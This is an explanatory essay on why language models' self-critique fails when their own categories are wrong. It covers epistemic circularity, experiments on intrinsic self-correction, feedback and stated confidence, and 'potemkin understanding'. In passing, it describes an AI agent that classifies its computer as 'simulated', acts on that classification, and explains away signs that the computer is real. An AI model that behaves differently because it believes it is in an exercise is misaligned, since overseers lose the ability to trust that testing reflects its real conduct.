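# Limits of AI self-critique when the system's own categories are wrong

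## What self-critique is, and what it means for a category to be wrong

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. It writes by adding its prediction to the text, then predicting again from the longer text. These models answer medical questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and developers often have them check their own work before a person sees it. A system's evaluation of its own output is called self-critique.

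To have a model critique its own answer, a developer gives it the question, the answer and a request such as "find any mistakes." The same network then predicts the text of a verdict, using the same learned numbers (its weights) that it used to write the answer. It has no separate knowledge of the subject to draw on when judging, so anything it had failed to learn when it wrote the answer is still missing.

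In intrinsic self-correction, the model also revises its answer, using no information from outside the model. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used two common forms. In the shorter form, the model answers, then receives the question and its answer again and writes a new one. The longer form adds an explicit critique before the new answer. Feedback from a search engine, a human reader or a running program would make the correction extrinsic, and *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) makes the same distinction. A model that repairs its program after reading an error message has shown that it can use the message, but not whether it could have found the mistake alone.

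Self-assessment is a broader term that covers any judgement a system makes about its own accuracy, conduct or abilities, including a stated confidence such as "90% sure". An introspective report is a model's statement about its own internal states or processes, such as "I added the tens first". These reports are harder to check than answers about the world because the evidence needed to check them is in the network's internal computations.

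### Categories, and three ways to sort a case wrongly

All of these judgements sort cases into right and wrong, allowed and forbidden, or rhyming and not rhyming. A category is a concept that a system uses to sort cases. It may be a word, a feature the system has learned internally, or a description of the system's own situation.

A category can be a word, such as "rhyme". Two English words rhyme when they sound alike from the last stressed vowel onwards, so "cough" rhymes with "off" but not with "though", despite the spelling. A category can also be an internal feature of a system. In the board game Go, players capture stones by surrounding them, and a connected group is "living" if the opponent cannot capture it however well they play. A Go program can represent this without a word for it, using a pattern of internal numbers that feeds its estimate of who is winning. A third kind of category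 describes the system's situation. An AI agent working on a computer may classify that computer as real or as "simulated", meaning that its files and network belong to an exercise, and its actions can depend on the classification.

Suppose a model approves "cough" and "though" as a rhyme. This may be a slip, a one-off error by a system that sorts similar cases correctly. It may be a misapplication, where the model has the right concept and would reject the pair in a plain list, but sorts it wrongly here because the user has just said how proud he is of the couplet. Or the model may have a faulty category, a concept whose sorting rule is itself wrong or missing. If its rule for rhyme is really a rule about spelling, it will approve "cough" and "though" every time. But because spelling and sound usually agree, it will also get "cat" and "hat" right, along with most of the pairs anyone is likely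 to try, so the faulty category can go unnoticed for a long time.

Four tests help tell these errors apart. In the first row of the table, a "fresh instance" is a new run of the same model that is given the evidence but not the earlier conversation.

| Test | Slip | Misapplication | Faulty category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a fresh instance | The error usually disappears | It disappears if the conversation caused it | It comes back |
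| Attribute the output to someone else | The critic can find the error under either name | The critic finds it only under the other name, if authorship was the trouble | The critic misses it under both names |
| Compare many verdicts with outside labels | Errors scatter | Errors gather around a kind of context | Errors gather around a kind of case |
| Change one feature of the case | The verdict has no steady link to the feature | The verdict follows something in the setting, such as who is asking | The verdict follows the wrong feature, such as spelling |

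None of the tests is enough alone. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) proposes that self-evaluation is weak evidence because the producer and the evaluator share ways of failing, and it recommends judging in a fresh context, even with the same model, to reduce this overlap. That should help with errors that the conversation introduced, but not with a spelling rule for rhyme, which is in the weights and so is present in every new run. Stav and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, where a model always takes its most probable next token, so an identical prompt tends to produce an identical error. The tester has to reword the question or allow some randomness before a repeated error means much.

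Changing the attributed author exposes only the misapplications that come from authorship, so it misses those caused by a flattering user. Changing one feature is the most informative about the rule itself (respell "cough" as "coff", keep the sound, and see whether the verdict changes), but it requires a guess about what the wrong rule might be. Outside labels don't require that guess, but they must come from somebody who has the right concept. Because the spelling rule would score very well on a list of a thousand easy rhymes, the labels must also cover enough awkward cases for a pattern to show.

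In practice, it can also be hard to tell a misapplied category from a faulty one. If every case a system meets has the same misleading context, the system will misapply a correct concept as regularly as if the concept were wrong, and only a change of context will show that it had the right concept.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how this difference affects the numbers. A model gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Of the wrong answers, 12 come from slips and 8 from a faulty category. The same model then acts as critic and passes or rejects each answer.

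| | Before | Rejected | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 80 | 4 | 76 |
| Slips | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Errors from the faulty category | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 13 | 87 |

The critique reduces the share of wrong answers from 20% to 12.6% (11 in 87). The faulty category caused 40% of the errors before the critique and causes 73% of those that remain, all of which passed the critique. A developer who saw only the total would miss this shift and might conclude that a more careful critic would remove the remaining errors.

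The critic's accuracy makes it look better than it is. It judged 85 of the 100 answers correctly, but a critic that approved everything would have judged 80 correctly. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, correct for this by subtracting the score a critic would get by always giving the more common verdict, which leaves this critic with 5 percentage points.

Suppose the critic reviews the surviving answers repeatedly, each time catching three quarters of the remaining slips and wrongly rejecting 5% of the remaining right answers. The share of errors falls to 10.8% after the second pass and 10.7% after the third, then rises to 11.0% after the fourth and 14.3% after the tenth, because the critic keeps rejecting right answers while the eight bad ones stay. Even if the critic made no false rejections after its first pass, the share could not fall below 8 in 84, or 9.5%.

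This arithmetic assumes that a critic judges afresh on every pass, which real critics do not do. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that performance levels off under repeated intrinsic self-correction across varied tasks, and attributed this to a fall in the model's uncertainty. A model can become less uncertain and still be wrong. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* suggests that repeated self-critique may even raise confidence without adding information.

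### Whether a source can vouch for itself

The eight surviving errors are an instance of an old problem in philosophy. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, compared using reason to prove its own reliability with asking a man whether he is honest. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Reid thought this was useless because the man would say yes whether or not he was honest.

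The term "epistemic circularity" comes from the American philosopher William Alston. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) considers the simplest argument that the senses are reliable, which is that they have a good track record. For example, someone believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and there is one, so that belief was right, as were most others like it. But someone has to look to establish that the goldfinch was there. A second observer also has to look, and if a camera is used, somebody must look at the photograph. Successful predictions have the same problem, because people use their senses to find out whether the predictions came true. The conclusion never appears among the premises, so the argument is not circular in the plain logical sense, but it is epistemically circular because anyone who accepts the premises is already relying on the senses in practice.

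Alston judged such arguments less harshly than their name suggests. If a person can be justified in believing there is a goldfinch without first having shown that sight is reliable, then a long run of such beliefs can justify the conclusion that sight is reliable. The circularity does prevent the argument from persuading someone who really doubts the source, and from providing "full reflective justification", in which the believer has defended every premise by argument. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?*, a later reply, contends that this view has worse consequences than Alston thought. Alston himself conceded in later work that a crystal-ball gazer could offer the same defence, because if the ball is reliable, its record as read from the ball will show that it is. This concession is damaging for AI systems because a developer who asks a model to review its own work does not yet know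 whether the model is reliable on that kind of case, and so is in the same position as Alston's doubter.

In an example from Jonathan Vogel, Roxanne has no idea whether her car's gas gauge works. Each day she reads it, believes the reading, and on that basis notes that the reading matches the contents of the tank. After many days of perfect agreement, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nearly all of them think something is wrong with it, even if the gauge works. In *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), Titelbaum says the fault is that Roxanne is conducting a "no-lose investigation". She starts without justification for trusting the gauge, and she knows in advance that her procedure will yield no evidence against it and will count in its favour if the gauge is good. Titelbaum argues that a test cannot support a conclusion if it could not have undermined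 it. A model that sorts rhymes by spelling and then checks them by spelling is running a no-lose investigation of its rule for rhyme.

*What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013) distinguishes bootstrapping from self-verification, which is more direct. Barnett's second character, Raymond, visits an island of knights, who answer every question correctly, knaves, who answer incorrectly, and fools, who answer at random. He asks a stranger, "Are you a knight?" and believes him when he says yes. Asking a model "are you sure?" resembles Raymond's self-verification, while having it grade a thousand of its own answers and report 95% resembles Roxanne's bootstrapping. Barnett defends, with qualifications, the view that self-reference adds no special defect. On this view, the mistake is to trust a source of unknown reliability on any matter. If he is right, a model's approval of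 its own rhyme deserves about as much trust as the rhyme did.

If we accepted no source until something else had shown it to be reliable, we could accept nothing, because that other source would need the same support. Philosophers who want to avoid total scepticism have therefore had to tolerate some circularity. Language models are an easier case. Alston called a source "basic" if nobody can support its reliability without drawing on the source itself, as with perception. A language model is not basic for the people who use it, because they can run the program it wrote or look the word up in a pronouncing dictionary, just as Roxanne could put a dipstick in the tank. The model's categories act as a basic source only in intrinsic self-correction, where the model gets no outside feedback.

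### Contradictions and failed predictions

A system that checks itself can still catch some of its errors. The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued that if our eyesight made random errors, it would give us many inconsistent beliefs and we would notice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his argument includes the objection that eyesight might instead be wrong systematically, and then we would go on trusting it. Slips are random errors, so asking the same question several times will often reveal them, but a faulty category is a systematic error and by this argument should stay hidden.

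The error stays hidden, though, only while none of the system's other knowledge bears on the same cases. A model that judges rhyme by spelling may classify "cough" and "though" as rhyming, but it may also be able to define rhyme and state that "cough" ends in an *f* sound and "though" in a vowel. Those statements contradict its verdict. A failed prediction can also expose the error. A Go program that counts a group as living in effect predicts that the group will stay on the board, and the opponent may then capture it.

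Alston's point about goldfinches also applies here, since the system must still interpret the outcome with its own concepts. But it can use different concepts from the ones being tested. The system can notice that stones have left the board without judging what makes a group alive, so the check could have come out badly, and Titelbaum's objection does not apply.

The strength of this reply depends on three conditions, none of which is guaranteed. The system needs a second way to assess the case without using the faulty category. Something has to prompt it to compare the two results, and simply asking it to check its answer may not be enough. It also has to identify which belief is wrong, which is difficult because a contradiction shows only that one of several beliefs is false. An agent that has classified its computer as simulated, for example, can interpret every sign that the computer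 is real as part of the simulation.

### Why checking is often easier than producing

Many AI researchers are, with good reason, more hopeful about self-critique than the philosophical argument would suggest. A model that cannot reliably produce good work may still be able to recognise it. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, listed "Evaluation is easier than generation" among five grounds for optimism in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), and said it holds in many domains, including alignment research.

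Satisfiability problems are the textbook case of solutions that are easier to check than to find. The solver gets a long logical formula and must find true-or-false values for its variables that make the whole formula true. Finding these values may take an enormous search, but checking a proposed set takes one reading of the formula. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends this idea to reasoning in general, where the producer has to discover an entire consistent chain of deductions and the checker only has to test whether a given chain holds.

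*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that a language model can learn to verify answers while its chance of producing a right one grows by no more than a constant factor. The theorem covers models whose own probabilities serve as scores for answers, and a model counts as a verifier if it scores right answers above wrong ones by a fixed margin. So a model that almost never finds a Hamiltonian cycle (a closed route through a network that visits every point exactly once) could learn to recognise one and still almost never find one.

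For plain facts, the gap resembles the human difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and tested the models as they learned. The models consistently learned to verify a fact before they learned to state it.

All of this assumes that the checker has the right standard. In a satisfiability problem, the standard is given in the question, so a model that can read the formula cannot be wrong about what counts as a solution. Stav and colleagues found that self-correction removed about 66% of the initial errors on such problems, on average across five models, and turned a right answer into a wrong one in at most 2.1% of items. On two benchmarks of difficult reasoning and expert knowledge, it made right answers wrong in up to 13.25% of items. The highest rate came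 from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, on multiple-choice reasoning questions. The model corrected wrong answers in only 12.75% of those items, so it ended slightly less accurate than it began. Stav and colleagues suggest that self-correction worked better on satisfiability problems because their solutions are easy to check, but caution that satisfiability is a single benchmark.

The question doesn't define rhyme, so the checker has to supply the standard. If it uses a rule about spelling, the check will be quick and easy but wrong. The claim that checking is easier is only about the effort of applying a standard, not about where the standard comes from.

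A checker can even be worse than the producer it checks. In another experiment, Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training text so that an invented fact had a new answer. The models then gave the new answer and almost stopped giving the old one. But when asked to verify answers, they still accepted the old one as well as the new one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state and attribute it to the training text, which never indicated that the old answer had become false. News of real-world changes seldom includes that information either.

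## Asking a model to check its own answers

In several early experiments on self-correction, a language model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then wrote a better one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that these gains depended on an answer key. The experimenters had asked the model for a revision only when its answer didn't match the key, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one.

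The answer key makes a large difference on multiple-choice questions. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and up to two revisions. A model that picked at random among the options it had not yet tried would have fixed a quarter of its wrong answers on the first retry and a third of the remainder on the second, reaching 87.9%. Guessing by elimination could therefore account for 12.1 of the 13.9 points gained.

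Huang and colleagues then tested the models without the answer key. Each model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again with access to its review. Besides CommonSenseQA, they used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The figures below are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
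|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
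| Llama 2 (70B) | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| Llama 2 (70B) | CommonSenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |

Unaided review never raised accuracy above that of the first answer. Some of the drops are too small to be meaningful, because the researchers tested every model except GPT-3.5 on at most 200 questions, where two percentage points is at most four questions. But GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA halved, and a missing concept cannot explain that, since the model had just answered those questions correctly. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to the request for a review. The wrong options in this test often sound relevant to the question, and a request to look for problems can push the model towards one of them. The new errors are therefore misapplications, because the request itself provides the misleading context.

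The effect of wording supports this reading. After one review of its maths answers, Llama 2 scored 43.5% when prompted to report any serious problems, but 58.0% when prompted only to verify the answer and explain. A reply, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024), argued that self-correction does work if the prompt is neutral and the temperature is zero. Those conditions may help, but they were not enough for GPT-4-Turbo or Llama 2, which Huang and colleagues ran at temperature zero with a prompt stating that the answer might be correct or incorrect. In newer experiments by Stav and colleagues, the revision prompt goes further by telling the model to keep its original logic if the critique found no errors.

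Huang and colleagues also compared review with a method that uses no critic, in which they sampled several answers to each GSM8K question and took the most common one. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 76.7% with one answer to 82.5% with three and 88.2% with nine. Voting tends to remove errors that change from one attempt to the next, so roughly half of the model's errors on school maths behaved like slips. The model gave the right answer to those questions more often than any particular wrong one, but still did not find the errors when it reviewed its work.

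### The same error in two places

A model that fails to correct an error may lack the knowledge to recognize it, or may have that knowledge and not use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these possibilities by placing an identically worded error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. In one version, the user asks for the sum of 1 and 1 and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter starts the model's reply with "The answer is 3" and has the model continue. In Tsui's example, the model corrects the user at some length but doesn't correct the same error in its own reply.

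Tsui calculates a model's "blind spot" by dividing its accuracy when the error is in its own turn by its accuracy when the error is in the user's turn, then subtracting the result from one. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's turn, but 20% of the time when it is in its own, has a blind spot of 75%. The test cases include 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school maths solutions with an inserted error, and 448 solutions containing errors that language models had made. Across 14 open models without special training in long reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Two closed Anthropic models had somewhat smaller blind spots, 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

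These are misapplications too. The models can add 1 and 1, but whether they use that ability depends on where the wrong sum appears in the conversation. Tsui avoids saying that the models favour their own work, because moving the error changes both who appears to have written it and whether the model is starting a new reply or continuing an old one.

When Tsui added the single word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. The likely reason is the training data. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "however" and "hold on" in collections of example answers used to train ordinary chat models, and the typical example contained none. In collections written by reasoning models, the typical example contained between 30 and 170. Tsui then trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples written by reasoning models, and its blind spot fell by 76%. Over 98% of those examples had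 nothing to do with maths, yet the model improved on maths problems, so the training had not simply taught it more maths.

Tsui also looked for the cause inside two small models. Tsui averaged the difference between their activations in the two versions of the test, which gave a pattern that tracked whose turn contained the error. Subtracting this pattern while the model processed its own error made it correct the error more often, while subtracting a random pattern of the same size mostly did not. But adding "Wait" hardly changed the activations along this pattern, so it must work in some other way.

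These results all concern errors that someone else planted in the model's reply. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They clearly had the knowledge to catch that share but had not applied it. The rest could come from missing knowledge, a faulty category, or hard problems, and moving an error to the user's turn doesn't show which. But the test does show that the large blind spot for planted errors is a poor guide to how many of its own errors a model could catch under better conditions.

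### Recovering from planted errors

Silver, Sun and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion from a similar experiment in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025). Each of seven models wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model then introduced an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15 or multiplication to division, and the first model continued as though it had written the altered text itself.

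DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, solved 96.4% of the GSM8K problems normally and only slightly fewer, 89.3%, after the alteration. Llama 3.3 70B, an ordinary chat model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B fell from 88.0% to 10.8%. Silver and colleagues emphasise that even models with no special training sometimes stopped and repaired the damage, while Tsui emphasises how often such models carry on. Their measurements agree better than their conclusions do. Tsui found blind spots of between 32% and 69% for the same Llama 3.3 70B, depending on the set of problems.

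In one repair, the problem stated that Eliza earns 1.2 times her usual rate for overtime, but the altered solution used 1.5. Llama worked out the wrong rate, then wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and corrected the error. The correct figure was in the question, so the model only had to compare two numbers. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that their inserted errors may be artificially easy to find because they look unlike the errors the models make themselves.

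A right final answer does not prove that the model noticed the error, either. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) planted errors in the same way and used a judge model to sort the continuations. The model openly corrected the error in 27% of them, reached the right answer without mentioning the error in 45%, and carried the error through to a wrong answer in 28%. Sorting by a set of fixed rules instead gave 18% corrected and 43% carried through. By either method, the model openly corrected the error in less than half of the cases where it reached the right answer.

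### What reinforcement learning changed

R1's resilience comes largely from how DeepSeek trained it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program compares the final answers with a key, and training makes the text of successful attempts more probable. Some of these attempts contain a wrong step followed by "wait" and a correction, so the model becomes more likely to go back and fix mistakes. The model also practises on its own errors. Tsui found that reasoning models have a blind spot close to zero, and in some cases slightly below it.

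Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to correct their own answers. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reported that a model's second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first on MATH, a set of competition problems, and described this as the first clearly positive gain from unaided correction. The training mostly taught the model to leave right answers alone. The rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose only from 9.5% to 14.5%.

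In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to teach models to correct their own mistakes with less computation than reinforcement learning requires. They borrowed an idea from self-driving cars, where engineers nudge a simulated car out of its lane during training so that it learns to steer back. They trained three small models on worked solutions to four-digit multiplication and four-by-four Sudoku problems. In a fifth of the solutions, they replaced one to four steps with a wrong step, the words "AH! I MADE A MISTAKE" and then the right step. They trained the models to produce the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step.

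The models learned to catch artificial errors but often failed on real ones. On Sudoku, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of artificial errors but only 8% of real errors made by a normally trained copy of the same model. In multiplication, it recognised 78% of the real errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of the artificial ones. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it repeated the same wrong step, sometimes directly after flagging the mistake. Overall accuracy in multiplication rose by less than five percentage points, and on Sudoku two of the three models gained about ten.

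Wu and colleagues had thought checking might be the obstacle, since checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. So they added Sudoku, where a glance at the row and column is enough to test a move, but the model's recognition of errors collapsed there too. They had also chosen the right kinds of error. When they generated 10,000 artificial errors for each of 100 faulty multiplications, the model's actual error was among them at least 95% of the time.

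The difference seems to lie in where the errors occur. The researchers placed artificial errors at random, so most landed where the model would have written the right step, and the wrong number looked out of place. A model's own errors occur where it gave the wrong step the highest probability. Wu and colleagues suspect that the wrong step remains the most probable after the model has announced a mistake, and sampling with some randomness hardly helped. If so, the models had learned to notice steps they would not have written themselves, rather than steps that were wrong. These were toy problems and models of only about a billion parameters, but the same doubt applies to every experiment with planted errors, including the encouraging results for R1.

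Studies of larger reasoning models have found similar results. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what eight of these models do after first reaching an answer in their reasoning traces. They usually keep checking, but the checking mostly confirms the answer. In most cases, fewer than 2% of these reflections turned a wrong answer into a right one. The figure is low partly because many reflections follow an answer that is already right. It also excludes corrections made before the first complete answer, where Silver and colleagues planted their errors. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) likewise found that reasoning models gain little from added self-correction methods, though these methods can improve accuracy on complex reasoning.

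In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) proposes the "error depth hypothesis", which holds that stronger models make fewer errors, but the ones that remain are deeper and harder to correct on review because they come from how the model understood the problem rather than from its arithmetic. Li gave three older models 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and asked them to fix the ones they had got wrong. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its 168 errors, and Claude 3 Haiku corrected 29.1% of its 148. DeepSeek-Chat, by far the most accurate of the three, corrected 16.7% of its 30 errors.

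The idea is plausible and close to the distinction between a slip and a faulty category, but Li's evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek-Chat's 16.7% is five of 30 errors, and its confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes both of the other results. The models labelled their own errors as arithmetic, logic or misreading, and a model that has misread a problem will have trouble recognising that it did. The labels also cannot cover all 30 errors, because Li puts 44% of DeepSeek-Chat's errors in the misreading group, and 13 out of 30 would be 43% while 14 would be 47%. Four out of nine would give 44%.

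Li also found that Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong, yet corrected 29% when asked to verify them and fix any errors. It must have corrected some of them by solving the problem again, without first finding an error. GPT-3.5 labelled 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong, but Li did not test the models on their correct solutions, so GPT-3.5 may simply tend to label solutions as wrong, even correct ones.

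### Corrections from outside

If a model's review of its own work fails because it cannot detect the error, pointing out the error should solve the problem. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this under near-ideal conditions. When a model got a problem wrong, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and often a full solution, explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model then tried again, up to ten times, with access to all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

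The comments helped a great deal. On AIME, a mathematics competition, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3%, 26.7 points more than when it learned only that its answer was wrong. But every model levelled off, usually after two to four rounds, below the accuracy it would have reached by using all the sound feedback it received. Even the best models stopped 15 to 25 points short of that accuracy on AIME, and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

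Jiang and colleagues then had another model sort the problems that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had still not solved after ten rounds on four of the tests. Human annotators agreed with its sorting on 96% of a sample. In 62.8% to 100% of these failures, depending on the test and on whether Claude used extended reasoning, the feedback was clear and accurate but Claude had not used it. The 100% figures come from tests where few problems were left.

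These failures are not slips, since the model had up to ten explanations of what was wrong. It is harder to say whether they reveal faulty categories. The best candidate is a task that required models to multiply five-digit numbers by the rules of base 16. No model scored above 20%, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet became nearly perfect at ordinary five-digit multiplication after feedback. This would happen if a habit of ordinary arithmetic overrode the stated rule, but GPT-4.1 mini also understood the task poorly and gave worse advice on it, which may explain the result instead.

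Other findings suggest that the earlier attempts contributed to the problem. On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong. When Jiang and colleagues drew 25 answers at a time and discarded any that had already failed, accuracy rose but still fell short of the target. Different models also got stuck on different questions, so the questions alone don't explain the problem. The researchers found no link between getting stuck and the model's initial confidence, the familiarity of the subject or the number of reasoning steps, and they did not settle on a cause. Giving the same explanation to a fresh instance of the model would be a useful next test.

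Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied the corrections models get from users. They took 500 difficult requests with good answers and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash damage each answer in four ways. In one example, Gemini removed the condition from a command to delete inactive accounts, so that it would delete every account. Gemini also wrote comments like those a user might make. Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then tried to repair the damaged answers with and without these comments. The comments raised the share of answers repaired from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini and from 42.7% to 77.9% for Qwen.

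The researchers then tested whether a model that cannot repair a fault can still recognise a repair. They collected pairs of answers by Qwen3-8B, one with the fault fixed and one without, and had Gemini 3 Flash choose the better one. Gemini preferred the repaired answer in 87.7% of cases where it had fixed the fault unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed a comment. Don-Yehiya and colleagues take this as a sign that models tend to fail at repairing and judging the same faults. The difference may also arise because some faults are subtle, and so harder for anyone to repair or notice.

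Gemini 3 Flash had planted every one of these faults on request and explained how to undo each one, so it evidently had the concepts it needed, at least when somebody directed it to the spot. The gap arose because it lacked that direction when there was no comment. The misses therefore look more like slips or misapplications than like a wrong rule.

Comments by real users also raised the repair rate, from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These rates are less certain, because human annotators often disagreed with the model that judged whether an answer had dealt with the complaint. The annotators' agreement with the model was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted faults.

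### Stated confidence

A model that cannot correct an answer could still include a confidence level to warn the reader. Such warnings are useful if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence are correct.

A model can be well calibrated overall and still have a faulty category. Suppose it judges whether 100 pairs of words rhyme, each time with 90% confidence, and gets 90 right. It is perfectly calibrated on that set. But if the ten it got wrong are the only pairs like "cough" and "though", then it is 90% confident and always wrong on pairs of that kind. This would show up only if someone scored those pairs separately.

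Models' explanations of their own errors are also unreliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six leading models could identify which answer a teenager had written. After an error, a model's account of what had gone wrong could conflict with its accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, so a good explanation in one conversation did not guarantee that a fresh instance would do better.

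The best-known test of whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the firm Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions, drawn from academic and industry sources, on 42 topics including law, health and software. A model may decline to answer. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and declined questions.

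On the results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the most right answers, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. That is about 57% of the questions it did not get right, give or take six points for rounding. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest such rate, at 4%.

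So the model with the most knowledge gave a wrong answer in more than half the cases where it lacked the right one. A low rate of such errors doesn't require much knowledge, either. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, came third with 8%. Models' knowledge has improved quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, the best models had net scores barely above zero. Fable scored 67 after Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed the questions that had become too easy.

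The hallucination rate combines two kinds of error. Sometimes a model is unsure but answers anyway. At other times it has learned something false or outdated and has no doubt to report. Asking the model to state its confidence in each answer would help to separate these errors. Low confidence in a wrong answer would mark a guess that the model could have withheld, while high confidence would suggest a false belief that is likely to survive another round of checking.

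## Concepts that models can define but misapply

A model can explain a rhyme scheme correctly and still fail to follow it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give an example from OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The model correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The researchers then gave it a four-line poem that lacked the last word of its third line. The first line ended in "out", but GPT-4o filled the gap with "soft". When asked separately, it correctly said that the two words do not rhyme.

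The researchers call this "potemkin understanding", after Potemkin villages, which were façades with nothing behind them. Their paper is the best-known attempt to measure how often a model can define a concept but not use it. The models they tested are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the method and the arguments about it still matter.

### Why definitions are good evidence about people

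The paper starts with a formal account of what it means to understand a concept. The account covers every string of text relevant to the concept. For the concept of a haiku, these strings include possible definitions and poems that might be haiku. An interpretation is a function that labels each string as valid (1) or invalid (0). Exactly one interpretation, f*, labels every string correctly.

Exams test whether someone understands a concept with a few questions, because nobody can check a person's judgment of every possible definition and example. According to Mancoridis and colleagues, this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, orderly ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, rather than 5, 7 and 5, will define it incorrectly and write incorrect ones, so a single question exposes the mistake. A keystone is a smallest set of questions that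 a person can answer entirely correctly only if they understand the concept.

A language model might interpret a concept in a way that no person does. For example, it could accept the 5-7-5 definition of a haiku and still count poems with eight syllables in the middle line as haiku. Such a model passes the keystone but misclassifies some poems, each of which is a "potemkin". So an exam written for people is a sound test of a model's understanding only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do.

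### Testing 32 concepts

To look for potemkins, the researchers chose 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing something because of what one has already spent on it). Seven models defined all 32, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. Each model then had to classify examples as true or false instances of the concepts, generate instances that met extra conditions, and edit examples so that they became or stopped being instances.

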